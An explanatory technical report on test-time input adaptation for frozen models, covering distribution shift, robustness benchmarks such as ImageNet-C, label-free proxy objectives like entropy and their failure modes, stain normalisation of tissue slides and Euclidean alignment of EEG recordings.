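# Test-time adaptation of a frozen model without labels: how changing only the inputs can restore accuracy, and when it reinforces errors

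## Frozen models, shifted data and missing labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained machine-learning system to new data while the system is in use, without anyone supplying correct answers. The best-known methods update some of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Input adaptation changes what the model receives and keeps the model frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed after deployment. It might brighten a photograph, redraw it or add a learned pattern to it. With a language model, it might reword the question.

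Fog, for example, can make an image classifier much less accurate. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and picks the wrong category for 23.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, added computer-generated fog of five thicknesses to the same photographs, and by their figures the error rate rose to about 54%. The fog changed only the pixels and left the photographed objects and their categories the same.

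Researchers call the data a model learned from the source distribution and the data it receives in use the target distribution. Any difference between them is distribution shift. Formally, each is a joint probability $p(x,y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$, which factors as $p(x)\,p(y|x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x|y)$. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, use the factors to sort shifts into four kinds:

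- Covariate shift: $p(x)$ changes while $p(y|x)$ stays the same. The inputs look different, but the right label for any given input does not change. Fog usually goes here.
- Label shift: $p(y)$ changes while $p(x|y)$ stays the same. During an outbreak of pneumonia, a hospital's scanner produces more scans of infected lungs, and each looks like the infected lungs of the year before.
- Concept shift: the inputs stay the same and the labels change, for instance because annotators follow a new rule.
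- Conditional shift: the classes stay equally frequent, but their appearance changes.

These kinds of shift overlap. Fog changes how every class looks but not how often each class occurs, so it also fits the formal definition of conditional shift. The difference between covariate and label shift still matters a lot for input adaptation, because a foggy image contains something to correct. Under pure label shift, every image already looks like a training image, so correcting it can't help, and the sensible remedy is to reweight the model's outputs for the new class frequencies. Xiao and Snoek find that the large majority of test-time methods address covariate shift.

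Ordinary retraining on a few thousand labelled foggy photographs would recover much of the lost accuracy, but the system has to give answers from the first foggy morning, before anyone can collect and label them. The original training data may be unavailable too, since owners often distribute a model without them for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit. With only the model and a stream of unlabelled inputs, adaptation has to optimize a proxy objective that can be computed without labels, such as prediction entropy (how spread out the model's class probabilities are).

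### The standard tests

The foggy photographs belong to ImageNet-C, the most common test in this field. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the set. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it has not seen in training. CIFAR-10-C applies the same types and severities to the 10,000 small test images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset that takes much less compute to run.

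Papers report results on these sets in several ways, and the numbers are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions and error is the remainder, so 44% error means 56% accuracy. Some papers average over all five severities and others use only the worst. Mean corruption error (mCE) is something else again. For each corruption $c$, it divides the model's error $E_{s,c}$, summed over the severities $s$, by that of AlexNet, an older and weaker network:

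$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. The division compensates for some corruptions being harder than others. AlexNet averages 81.9% error in fog, so ResNet-50's fog score of 66 means an actual error of 66% of 81.9%, or about 54%. ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7, but undoing the division for all 15 corruptions gives a plain average error of about 61%. Some papers, such as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), report both mCE and average error.

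A relative version of mCE first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it compares how far accuracy falls. On that measure ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images mainly because it is more accurate overall.

Synthetic fog is a convenient substitute for real change, but other test sets use pictures that no algorithm has corrupted. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, embroidery, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 has 7.9% error on ordinary images of those classes and 63.9% on the renditions. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

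ImageNet-A scores need more careful interpretation. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded unmodified photographs, removed every one that their ResNet-50 classifiers got right, and picked clear images from the rest. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures. They estimate that people label about 90% of the final set correctly. A low score for another network shows that it also fails on the kinds of photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, but is weak evidence of how often such photographs turn up in practice. ResNet-50's own score is near zero because the images it classified correctly were removed.

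Recent models score much higher than the early ones. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a seven-billion-parameter model of the same name, trained on unlabeled images. Its developers then froze the model and trained only a linear classifier on top, using ImageNet.

| Test set | Size | Accuracy of an early model | Accuracy of DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 images, 200 classes | 36.1% (ResNet-50) | 91.1% |
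| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes | 12.0% (AlexNet) | 71.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 images, 200 classes | about 2% (DenseNet-121) | 86.9% |

Part of this progress may reflect a change in the source distribution. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave out drawings and paintings, so renditions are far from anything in that training set. A broader training set may include many drawings, which would make ImageNet-R a much smaller shift for a model trained on it.

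Current models still lose accuracy on shifted images. DINOv3 scores 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet images, 17 points above its score on sketches. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 families under nine common image changes and found them generally not robust. Glass blur, which distorts an image like a frosted window, cut the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier built on such a model by 9.4%. Results on ResNet-50 are still useful for comparing methods, but they are a poor guide to how much a method will improve a current model, which has less lost accuracy to recover.

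### Input, weights or output

A model with weights $\theta$ maps an input $x$ to a prediction $f_\theta(x)$. Adaptation can replace $x$ with a corrected input, replace $\theta$ with updated weights, or leave both alone and adjust the prediction afterwards. Xiao and Snoek, who reviewed more than 400 papers, divide the field more finely, into methods that adapt the model, the inference, the normalisation, the sample or the prompt. Adapting the sample and adapting the prompt are both forms of input adaptation.

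An early experiment by Hendrycks and Dietterich suggests that changing only the input can make a frozen model less accurate. They passed every image through a standard denoising filter before classification and set the filter's strength from an estimate of the image's noise, which should have left clean images almost unchanged. The mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They explained that the filter removed fine detail from images without noise, and that this blurring wiped out the gains on noisy ones. A different filter, which evens out local contrast, lowered the mCE to 74.5, but they also retrained the network for five epochs on filtered images, so the result is not evidence about a frozen model.

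The usual point of comparison is *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), which changes the model's weights. It adapts only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers. For each batch of test images, Tent replaces the means and variances stored during training with ones computed from that batch. It then takes one gradient step on these layers' scale and shift parameters, which make up under 1% of the model, to lower the entropy of the predictions. The step comes after the prediction, so it only benefits the next batch.

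On ImageNet-C, Tent reached 44.0% error averaged over severities, against 49.9% for updating the means and variances alone and 50.2% for the best robust training method of the time that used no outside images. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, it cut error from 40.8% to 14.3%, but updating the statistics alone cut it to 17.3%, so most of the gain came from the statistics rather than from minimizing entropy. Tent can also make a model worse. With handwritten digits as the source and photographed house numbers as the target, it raised error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Wang and colleagues suggested that adapting the input might be a more general alternative.

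### Why a model may have to stay frozen

The most concrete reasons for keeping a model frozen come from hardware. Before putting a model on a phone or an embedded chip, engineers usually quantise it, storing its numbers at low precision, for example 8 bits instead of 32. Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, point out that the rounding steps in such a model are not differentiable, so the gradients that Tent relies on vanish as they pass back through the layers. Some specialised chips also have the weights hard-coded. Memory is another constraint, because computing gradients requires storing the intermediate results of every layer. In their measurements on a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), Tent needed 5,165 MB, while their own method, which only runs the model forwards, needed 832 MB.

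Quantised models also seem to need adaptation more. Deng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks*, compared one vision transformer at different precisions and found that the gap between its accuracy on clean and corrupted data widened markedly as the number of bits fell. They also prove that, for linear models, the extra loss from quantisation under a perturbed input is proportional to $1/2^{2n}$, where $n$ is the number of bits, so going from 8 bits to 6 would multiply it by 16. Real networks are not linear, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

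Other reasons are legal or organisational. A company that rents a vision model through a web service can send images and read predictions, but someone else owns the weights. In the master's thesis *Unsupervised Few-Shot Sample Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Minimization*, Oprescu (2025) adds medical devices as an example, claiming that any change to a certified model invalidates its approval in the United States and Europe. This is too strong as a general rule, because Section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the regulator approve a plan for later changes together with the device. But such a plan seems hard to write for a model that every new batch of images alters in a way nobody can specify beforehand.

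Even an owner who can change the weights may prefer to keep a single tested version. Updates that help in fog can reduce accuracy on clear days, and Niu and colleagues note that leaving the weights alone reduces this risk of forgetting. A correction outside the model is also easy to remove. One frozen model often serves several tasks at once, as DINOv3 does for classification, object detection and depth estimation, so changing it for one task would affect the others.

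### What the adapter can see, and what it keeps

A model is frozen if its weights do not change, regardless of how much of the model a method can inspect. With white-box access, a method can read the weights and internal features and compute gradients. With black-box access, it can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box is a loose term for anything in between, such as being able to run the model forwards and read its internal features but not compute gradients.

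A method can need more access to the model than its motivation suggests. Oprescu's thesis motivates input adaptation partly by citing commercial web services that return only predictions. Its method multiplies all pixel values by one learned number, but it finds that number using gradients passed back through the frozen model, which a web service does not provide. With only one number to tune, a few extra queries could probably replace the gradient, provided the service returns class probabilities and not just the top label. The forward-only method of Niu and colleagues needs no gradients, but it reads features from every layer and inserts its own vectors, so it is grey-box.

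Methods also differ in what they carry from one input to the next. Episodic adaptation starts over for each input or batch. Online adaptation keeps what it has learned, which saves work and lets evidence build up, but a bad update also carries over to later inputs. Tent normally runs online. It can't adapt to a single image in classification, because it could minimize the entropy of one prediction simply by putting all the probability on whichever class is already ahead. Tent also worked episodically in segmentation, where the model labels every pixel and one image therefore supplies many predictions. Wang and colleagues report a third arrangement, offline adaptation, which adapts on the whole test set before predicting. It reduced Tent's ImageNet-C error from 44.0% to 42.3%, but it makes every user wait for the last image.

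A system with a frozen model can still retain information from earlier inputs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts prompts and external memory as part of a model's state, along with its normalisation layers. If a learned prompt is kept from Monday to Tuesday, the system's behaviour on Tuesday depends on Monday's inputs, even though the model's weights have not changed.

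### The border of input adaptation

A prompt is material added to the input to change a frozen model's behaviour. It can be a pattern of pixels, a piece of text or a set of learned vectors. Text and other context placed before a language model's question are clearly part of the input. Learned vectors are a less obvious case because they are usually added after the model has converted the image or text into vectors, and inserting them requires more than black-box access. This report counts them as input adaptation because they join the sequence before the first main layer, and the rest of the model runs unchanged.

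Two related approaches also leave the weights unchanged, but they are outside this report's scope because they don't change the input. One shifts the features inside the network, and the other corrects the output class probabilities. The forward-only method combines a learned prompt with a shift of the final layer's features towards their average on source data. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, it reaches 66.3% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for Tent, which changes the weights of the same vision transformer. This is a fair comparison between changing weights and leaving them fixed, but the prompt accounts for only part of the result.

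## Objectives that stand in for the missing labels

An adapter that brightens a foggy photograph has to choose how much to brighten it. If it had the true label $y$, it could choose the change $\delta$ to the input $x$ that minimizes the classifier's training loss, $-\log p(y\,|\,x+\delta)$. Without the label, it needs a proxy objective computed from the input, the model's outputs or features, and sometimes a few numbers saved from training.

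A proxy correlates with accuracy across images if the model is right more often on images with better scores. Adaptation depends on a stronger relationship, in which improving a particular image's score also makes the model more likely to be right about that image. Much of the evidence for the common proxies shows only correlation, and all of them have false solutions, which improve the score without improving the answers.

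### Prediction entropy

For class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k .$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes have equal probability, which is about 6.9 nats for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An input method lowers entropy by changing $\delta$.

Wang and colleagues chose entropy for Tent because of two patterns they observed on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10-C. Predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and heavier corruption raised both entropy and loss. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), which is about reasoning in language models, points out that entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities while correctness depends on an outside set of valid answers, so nothing guarantees that the two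 correlate, though many studies find that they do. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that when the small language model Qwen3-4B worked on competition mathematics, its correct solutions typically had lower entropy on easy and medium problems, but not reliably on hard ones. If the same holds for images, entropy is least informative on hard inputs, which most need correcting.

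A similar objective is the pseudo-label loss, $-\log p_{\hat y}$, where $\hat y$ is the class the model predicts. Minimizing it also raises the probability of that class, whether or not it is correct.

*ZEROSIAM* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to lower entropy without improving accuracy. A model can give the same confident answer to every input, or it can inflate its logits, the raw class scores that softmax turns into probabilities. A frozen model's weights can't grow, but changing the input can also inflate the logits. In a linear classifier with no constant term, doubling every pixel value doubles every logit, which lowers the entropy without changing any answer.

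### Agreement across altered copies

Another approach is to crop, mirror or recolour an image several times and compare the predictions. MEMO, as *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, averages the predictions over the copies and minimizes the entropy of the average. MEMO updates the weights, but the same score could guide a change to the input. For $B$ copies with predictions $p_i$ and average $\bar p$,

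$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p).$$

The KL divergence measures how far each prediction lies from the average, so the score includes disagreement between predictions as well as the uncertainty in each one. If one crop gives 90% cat and 10% dog, and another gives the reverse, each prediction has an entropy of only 0.33 nats. But their average is an even split, which has the two-class maximum of 0.69 nats.

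Cropping a photograph of a cat usually leaves a photograph of a cat, so an answer that changes with the crop probably depends on an incidental detail. But a stable answer can still be wrong. If fog makes every crop look like a geyser, the model will answer "geyser" each time. Chen and colleagues discuss another problem, for training methods that only match the features of two copies of an image. A network can match them perfectly by producing the same features for every image. A strong enough pattern added to every image might have the same effect on a frozen model by obscuring the picture. The alterations also have to suit the task, since turning a 6 upside down makes a 9.

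Some methods apply the same identity to a batch of different images, where $\bar p$ should have *high* entropy. *CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) maximizes $H(\bar p)$ minus the mean entropy of the individual predictions, which favours predictions that are individually confident and vary across the batch. The paper also shows that this stops helping when corruption makes the features of all images nearly alike. Every $p_i$ is then close to $\bar p$, and the difference is close to zero whatever the shared answer is, so *CAMA* adds a term that pulls $\bar p$ towards an estimate of the class frequencies. Favouring variety can also cause errors when the batch has little of it, for example when images from a road camera show almost only cars.

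### Contrastive learning and other invented tasks

Self-supervised losses set the model a task whose answer comes from the input itself. A program can turn an image by 90 degrees and have a network predict the angle, without anyone knowing what the image shows. Contrastive learning instead takes the features $q$ of one altered copy and tries to pick out the other copy of the same image, with features $k^+$, from a set of $N$ candidates:

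$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k^+/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(q \cdot k_j/\tau)}.$$

The sum includes $k^+$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates similar candidates. Constant features are no longer a solution, because they make all the products equal and give a loss of $\log N$, the same as guessing.

The loss is less closely tied to accuracy than entropy is, because it never refers to the classes. People usually hope that matching two crops of a photograph requires some of the same features as naming the object in it. If so, a correction that makes the matching easier, such as a learned pattern over the image, may recover features that the classifier needs. But the crops may also match by background colour, or by the corruption if each photograph has its own pattern of fog. The loss also pushes apart two photographs of different dogs, because no label puts them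 in the same class. Wang and colleagues warn that too much progress on an invented task can interfere with the real one, and that methods of this kind have to limit or mix their updates. Predicting rotations also requires training an output for angles in advance, because an ordinary classifier doesn't have one.

### Matching stored source statistics

Before deployment, the owner can run the model on source data and save the mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ of its internal features. This takes far less space than the data. During use, the adapter looks for a change to the batch $X$ that brings the features back to those values:

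$$L = \|\mu(X+\delta) - \mu_s\|^2 + \|\sigma(X+\delta) - \sigma_s\|^2 .$$

The rationale is that the model's last layer learned to separate classes among features with roughly these statistics, and a shift such as fog changes them. *COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2024) notes that the forward-only method of Niu and colleagues minimizes both entropy and a discrepancy of this kind.

Matching averages doesn't ensure that individual inputs are classified correctly. Suppose a single feature equals −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, with both equally common and the decision boundary at 0. Swapping all the cats and dogs would leave the mean at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, but every answer would be wrong. A small correction is unlikely to cause a complete swap, so label shift is a more practical worry. In a batch with 90% dogs, the mean is 0.8 and the model needs no correction. Matching the mean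 subtracts 0.8 from every value and leaves the dogs at 0.2, where a little noise puts many of them on the wrong side of the boundary.

### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model trained on source images represents which images are probable, as a distribution $p_s$. The adapter can then look for a repaired image $x'$ that is probable under $p_s$ and still close to the original $x$:

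$$L = -\log p_s(x') + \lambda\, d(x, x').$$

Here $d$ is a distance measure and $\lambda$ sets how close $x'$ must stay to $x$. This suits covariate shift because it moves inputs back to where the classifier had many training examples.

However, $p_s(x')$ is high for any ordinary-looking image, including one of the wrong object. With $\lambda = 0$, every input would turn into the same most probable image, and with a very large $\lambda$, the fog would stay. At intermediate values, the generator replaces whatever the fog hid with details that were common in its training data, so it may turn a rare breed of dog into a common one.

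A classifier can also serve as a crude generative model of its inputs. Zhang and colleagues give the objective, called energy, as $E(x) = -\log \sum_k \exp f_k(x)$, where $f_k(x)$ are the logits. One can read $\exp(-E(x))$ as the probability of $x$, up to a constant that depends only on the weights. This constant is fixed when the weights are frozen, so lowering an input's energy is the same as raising its likelihood. But adding 1 to every logit lowers the energy by 1 and leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so lowering the energy need not change the answer.

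### Why entropy descent on one input keeps its answer

A linear classifier with two classes is simple enough to work out exactly. Its logit is $z = w\cdot x + b$, the probability of the positive class is $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the classifier answers "positive" when $z > 0$. The entropy is

$$H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Differentiating gives $dH/dp = \log\frac{1-p}{p} = -z$, and the sigmoid has $dp/dz = p(1-p)$, so

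$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

Since $p(1-p)$ is always positive, the derivative has the opposite sign to $z$, and descent pushes $z$ further in the direction it already has. The gradient with respect to the input is this derivative times $w$. A step of size $\eta$ on the input therefore changes the logit to

$$z_{\text{new}} = z\,\bigl(1 + \eta\,\|w\|^2\,p(1-p)\bigr).$$

The factor in brackets is greater than 1 for any positive step size, so the prediction becomes more confident and never flips. This procedure therefore can't correct mistakes.

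In a deep network, the gradient describes the logit only near the current input, so a large step may land where the network responds differently. With more classes, changing the input can also have a different effect from changing the logits. Kang and Guo prove that an entropy step taken directly on the logits raises the top one the most, so the leading class increases its lead. A step on the input changes all the logits together through the network's weights, so a runner-up with larger weights could overtake the leading class. The answer may therefore flip, but nothing in the objective makes it flip towards the true label.

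### A correction shared by several inputs

Adding a single $\delta$ to several inputs can change answers even in the linear case. Suppose three inputs have logits 2, 1 and −0.5. Each contributes $z\,p(1-p)$ to the shared correction, or 0.210, 0.197 and −0.117, with a mean of 0.096. If the step size times $\|w\|^2$ equals 6, one descent step on the mean entropy adds $6 \times 0.096 \approx 0.58$ to every logit, which raises the third from −0.5 to about 0.08 and changes its predicted class.

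| Logit before | Logit after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.58 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| −0.50 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| | **Mean** | **0.54** | **0.47** |

The input at −0.5 flips from negative to positive, and the mean entropy falls from about 0.54 to 0.47 nats. With the same numbers in the table, the flip may well repair a mistake if fog had lowered all three logits by the same amount, but it creates a mistake if this was the only truly negative input.

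The correction is effectively a vote in which each input is weighted by its pull, $|z|\,p(1-p)$. The pull is largest at a logit of about 1.54, or 82% confidence, and small for inputs that are near the boundary or very confident. A second step of the same size adds about 0.82, after which all three inputs pull the same way. A method that processes one image at a time can take the same kind of vote over altered copies of that image, and so can overturn an answer that plain entropy descent would only reinforce.

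Lee, Das and colleagues (2023) saw something similar on real data in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*. They ran Tent for a long time on CIFAR-10-C. On images the model had got wrong, its confidence in its original answer mostly fell, although each image's own gradient was pushing that confidence up. The gradients from correct images were similar to one another and outweighed the rest. The change in confidence was also a much better sign of correctness than the confidence itself, ranking a random correct prediction above a random wrong one about 89% of the time, compared with 58%. So the combined gradient often pushes the model in the right direction, at least when correct predictions dominate it.

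### Equal entropy, unequal accuracy

Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, prove that entropy does not depend on the sign of the logit. Since $\mathrm{sigmoid}(-z) = 1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$, and entropy is the same for $p$ and $1-p$, the logits $z$ and $-z$ have equal entropy. With more than two classes, shuffling the class names leaves the entropy unchanged. Two adapted models can therefore disagree about many inputs but be equally confident on every one, and so have the same entropy.

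To see how much this matters in practice, researchers tested DeYO, which minimizes entropy and filters images by how much a prediction changes when the shapes in the image are destroyed. They ran it five times on ImageNet-C's zoom blur at the highest severity, feeding a vision transformer one image at a time and changing only the random seed.

| Seed | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
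| 1 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 2 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 3 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 4 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

Across the five runs, the final entropy was 0.245 ± 0.003, while the accuracy was 38.4 ± 4.8%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-worst accuracy. Every run beat the unadapted model, which scored 27.1%, so the objective was useful here even though its final value didn't distinguish good results from mediocre ones. Five runs on one corruption are a small sample, and on most other corruptions DeYO's accuracy varied by well under one point between seeds.

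Shamsi and colleagues responded by adapting three copies of the normalisation layers and averaging their predictions, which raised accuracy on this corruption to 47.2%. Also penalising the copies for agreeing too closely raised it to 54.8%.

These experiments changed weights, but the proof concerns only the output probabilities, so it applies equally to methods that change the input. The size of the spread is probably different for those methods, since it depends on what the method can adjust. A single brightness setting can lower entropy in only a few ways, while a free pattern over a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 adjustable numbers, so freezing the weights doesn't by itself make the problem well constrained.

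### Early gains and later losses

Entropy contains little information about the right answer, yet minimizing it can improve accuracy. The model's confident, correct predictions seem to explain only part of this improvement. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran Tent on moderately noisy ImageNet images after removing the 45% that the model initially classified correctly. Accuracy on separate held-out images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when they removed nothing. When they also removed every image whose true label was among the model's ten best guesses, accuracy rose by 7.9 points.

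Their own explanation concerns features, the internal representation that the last layer turns into class scores. They followed a ResNet-50 through 50,000 steps of Tent on three families of corrupted images, using 16 broad classes. At intervals they grouped the features of the test images into 16 clusters and measured how compact and well separated the clusters were. They also paired each cluster centre with the average feature of a class on clean ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two.

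The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. While it was rising, the cluster centres stayed about as close to the clean class averages as before, or moved closer. They drifted away once accuracy began to fall, and the further they drifted, the more it dropped (a correlation of −0.79). This would account for the result with the wrong images removed, because tightening a cluster near the position the last layer was trained to recognise can help even if the model initially mislabelled every image used for the tightening. The turning point varied from one dataset to another, so no fixed number of steps is safe.

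As adaptation continues, error can rise well above that of the unadapted model. In experiments by Lee and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C, the unadapted model had 18.3% error. With Tent, error was 12.6% after one pass through the 15 corruptions and 45.8% after fifty.

Some shifts skew a model's predictions toward one class before adaptation starts, and entropy minimization can make the skew worse. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, tested a ResNet-50 on the heaviest ImageNet-C fog. Only 0.2% of the images showed geysers, but the model labelled 25.5% of all images "geyser" before adaptation, plausibly because fog looks like steam, and 99.3% after entropy minimization. On tissue slides, the effect of adaptation varied by hospital. At one hospital, the share of slides the model labelled normal fell from 62.8% to 52.4%, close to the true 49.8%. At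 another, where 49.6% were normal, it rose from 85% to 100%, so the adapted model missed every tumour.

Nielen and colleagues conclude that the initial skew determines the outcome. When a shift has merged the features of two classes, descent tightens the merged cluster on one side of the boundary. Kang and Guo give a bound for the end of this process, when the model ranks the same class first for every input in a batch. That class's average probability is then at least $e^{-\bar H}$, where $\bar H$ is the batch's mean entropy. At a mean entropy of 0.1 nats, the average probability is at least 90%.

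All of these experiments changed the normalisation layers, so their step counts and percentages can't be used to predict those for input adaptation. But Tent kept the last layer fixed, as in a frozen model, so an input correction that moves features away from those the layer was trained on should fail in the same way. This is a reason to combine entropy with stored source statistics, which penalize that shift. A skewed start is also a danger here, because a pattern learned from many foggy images is a shared correction, and a quarter of those images would push it towards "geyser".

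## Matching the statistics of test inputs to the training data

If a new camera makes every picture darker than the training photographs, an adapter can measure the difference and undo it with arithmetic. The stored source statistics here describe the inputs themselves, not the model's internal features. If the source inputs have mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$, and a batch of target inputs has $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, the adapter changes each input $x$ to

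$$x' = \sigma_s\,\frac{x-\mu_t}{\sigma_t} + \mu_s .$$

With several channels, such as the red, green and blue of a photograph, covariance matrices take the place of the standard deviations:

$$x' = \Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}(x-\mu_t) + \mu_s .$$

This version also restores the correlations between channels. Neither formula uses anything from the model, so both work with black-box access, and neither has a step size or stopping point to choose. But like feature matching, both are vulnerable to label shift, because the statistics also change when the camera photographs different things.

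### Stain normalisation of tissue slides

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue before examining them, most often with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The exact shades depend on the laboratory's procedure and the scanner. Stain normalisation converts a slide's colours to those of a reference slide.

The simplest method matches the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel. Other methods separate the two stains first. If $I_0$ is the brightness of the lamp and $I$ is the light that gets through the tissue, then $-\log(I/I_0)$ is roughly proportional to the amount of stain. These methods can therefore write it as $SC$, where $S$ holds the colours of the two stains and $C$ holds their amounts at each pixel. They then replace $S$ with the reference slide's stain colours, $S_{\text{ref}}$, and redraw the slide as $I_0\exp(-S_{\text{ref}}\,C)$.

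Differences between laboratories affect even large recent models. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten foundation models, networks pretrained on many slides and then used as feature extractors. In most of them, the features clustered more clearly by medical centre than by biological class.

*When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) tested models on two versions of a public collection of colorectal tissue images, one with stain normalisation and one without. The models' mean balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) was 94.0% with normalisation and 86.9% without. Averaging predictions over rotated and mirrored copies of each image added only 0.3 points on either version, so colour was a much larger source of error than orientation.

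Results on data from outside the training distribution are less consistent. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) tested classifiers built on three foundation models on three such sets, before and after stain normalisation:

| Test set | UNI | Prov-GigaPath | Virchow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7% → 89.2% | 71.6% → 73.0% | 78.1% → 87.9% |
| 2 | 81.6% → 82.6% | 69.0% → 69.1% | 80.1% → 82.0% |
| 3 | 72.2% → 58.9% | 52.1% → 63.9% | 52.6% → 57.2% |

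Accuracy rose in seven of the nine cases. On the third set, normalisation lowered UNI's accuracy by 13 points but raised Prov-GigaPath's by 12, so the benefit depends on the model as well as on the slides. UNI's accuracy may have fallen because the model was already fairly accurate on those colours and the normalised images were less like its training data.

*SemaNorm* (2026) found that conventional normalisation noticeably shifts the features even of models that are robust to staining, which suggests that it changes more than colour. The paper's own normaliser is trained with penalties for altering the tissue's structure or its foundation-model features. It gave the best accuracy on unseen hospitals of the normalisers compared, but the comparison left out other learned normalisers such as StainGAN.

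Colour also carries some information about the diagnosis. A tumour packed with nuclei takes up more haematoxylin than the tissue around it, so its slide is more purple in any laboratory. Matching the slide's average colour to a reference slide with fewer nuclei would remove part of that difference. Separating the stains first should be safer, provided the program then changes only the shade of purple and not the amount of stain.

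### Euclidean alignment of brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In a common kind of brain–computer interface, the user imagines moving the left or right hand, and a classifier predicts which hand from the EEG. Recordings vary so much between people that a classifier trained on some users often does poorly on a new one.

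He and Wu (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposed a correction called Euclidean alignment. Each trial is a matrix $X_i$ with one row per electrode and one column per moment in time. For each person, the method averages the covariance matrices of $n$ trials and multiplies every trial by the inverse square root of the average:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i X_i^{\top}, \qquad \tilde X_i = \bar R^{-1/2} X_i .$$

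For every person, the average covariance of the aligned trials is then the identity matrix. Suppose two electrodes record uncorrelated signals, and the first signal is twice as strong as the second. Then $\bar R$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the alignment halves the first signal. If the signals are correlated, the alignment also mixes them so that their covariance averages to zero across trials.

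Recordings from the people in the training data are aligned in the same way, so the classifier only ever sees aligned recordings. A classifier trained on raw recordings couldn't use the method as it stands. He and Wu contrast this method with CORAL, an earlier technique that transforms the source features to resemble the target. CORAL doesn't suit a frozen model, because the classifier would need retraining for every new target.

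He and Wu trained on all but one person and tested on the one left out. Alignment raised mean accuracy from 59.7% to 79.8% in a group of seven people and from 67.8% to 73.5% in a group of nine. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose for 14 of the 16 people and fell slightly for the other two, in one case from 77.1% to 72.9%.

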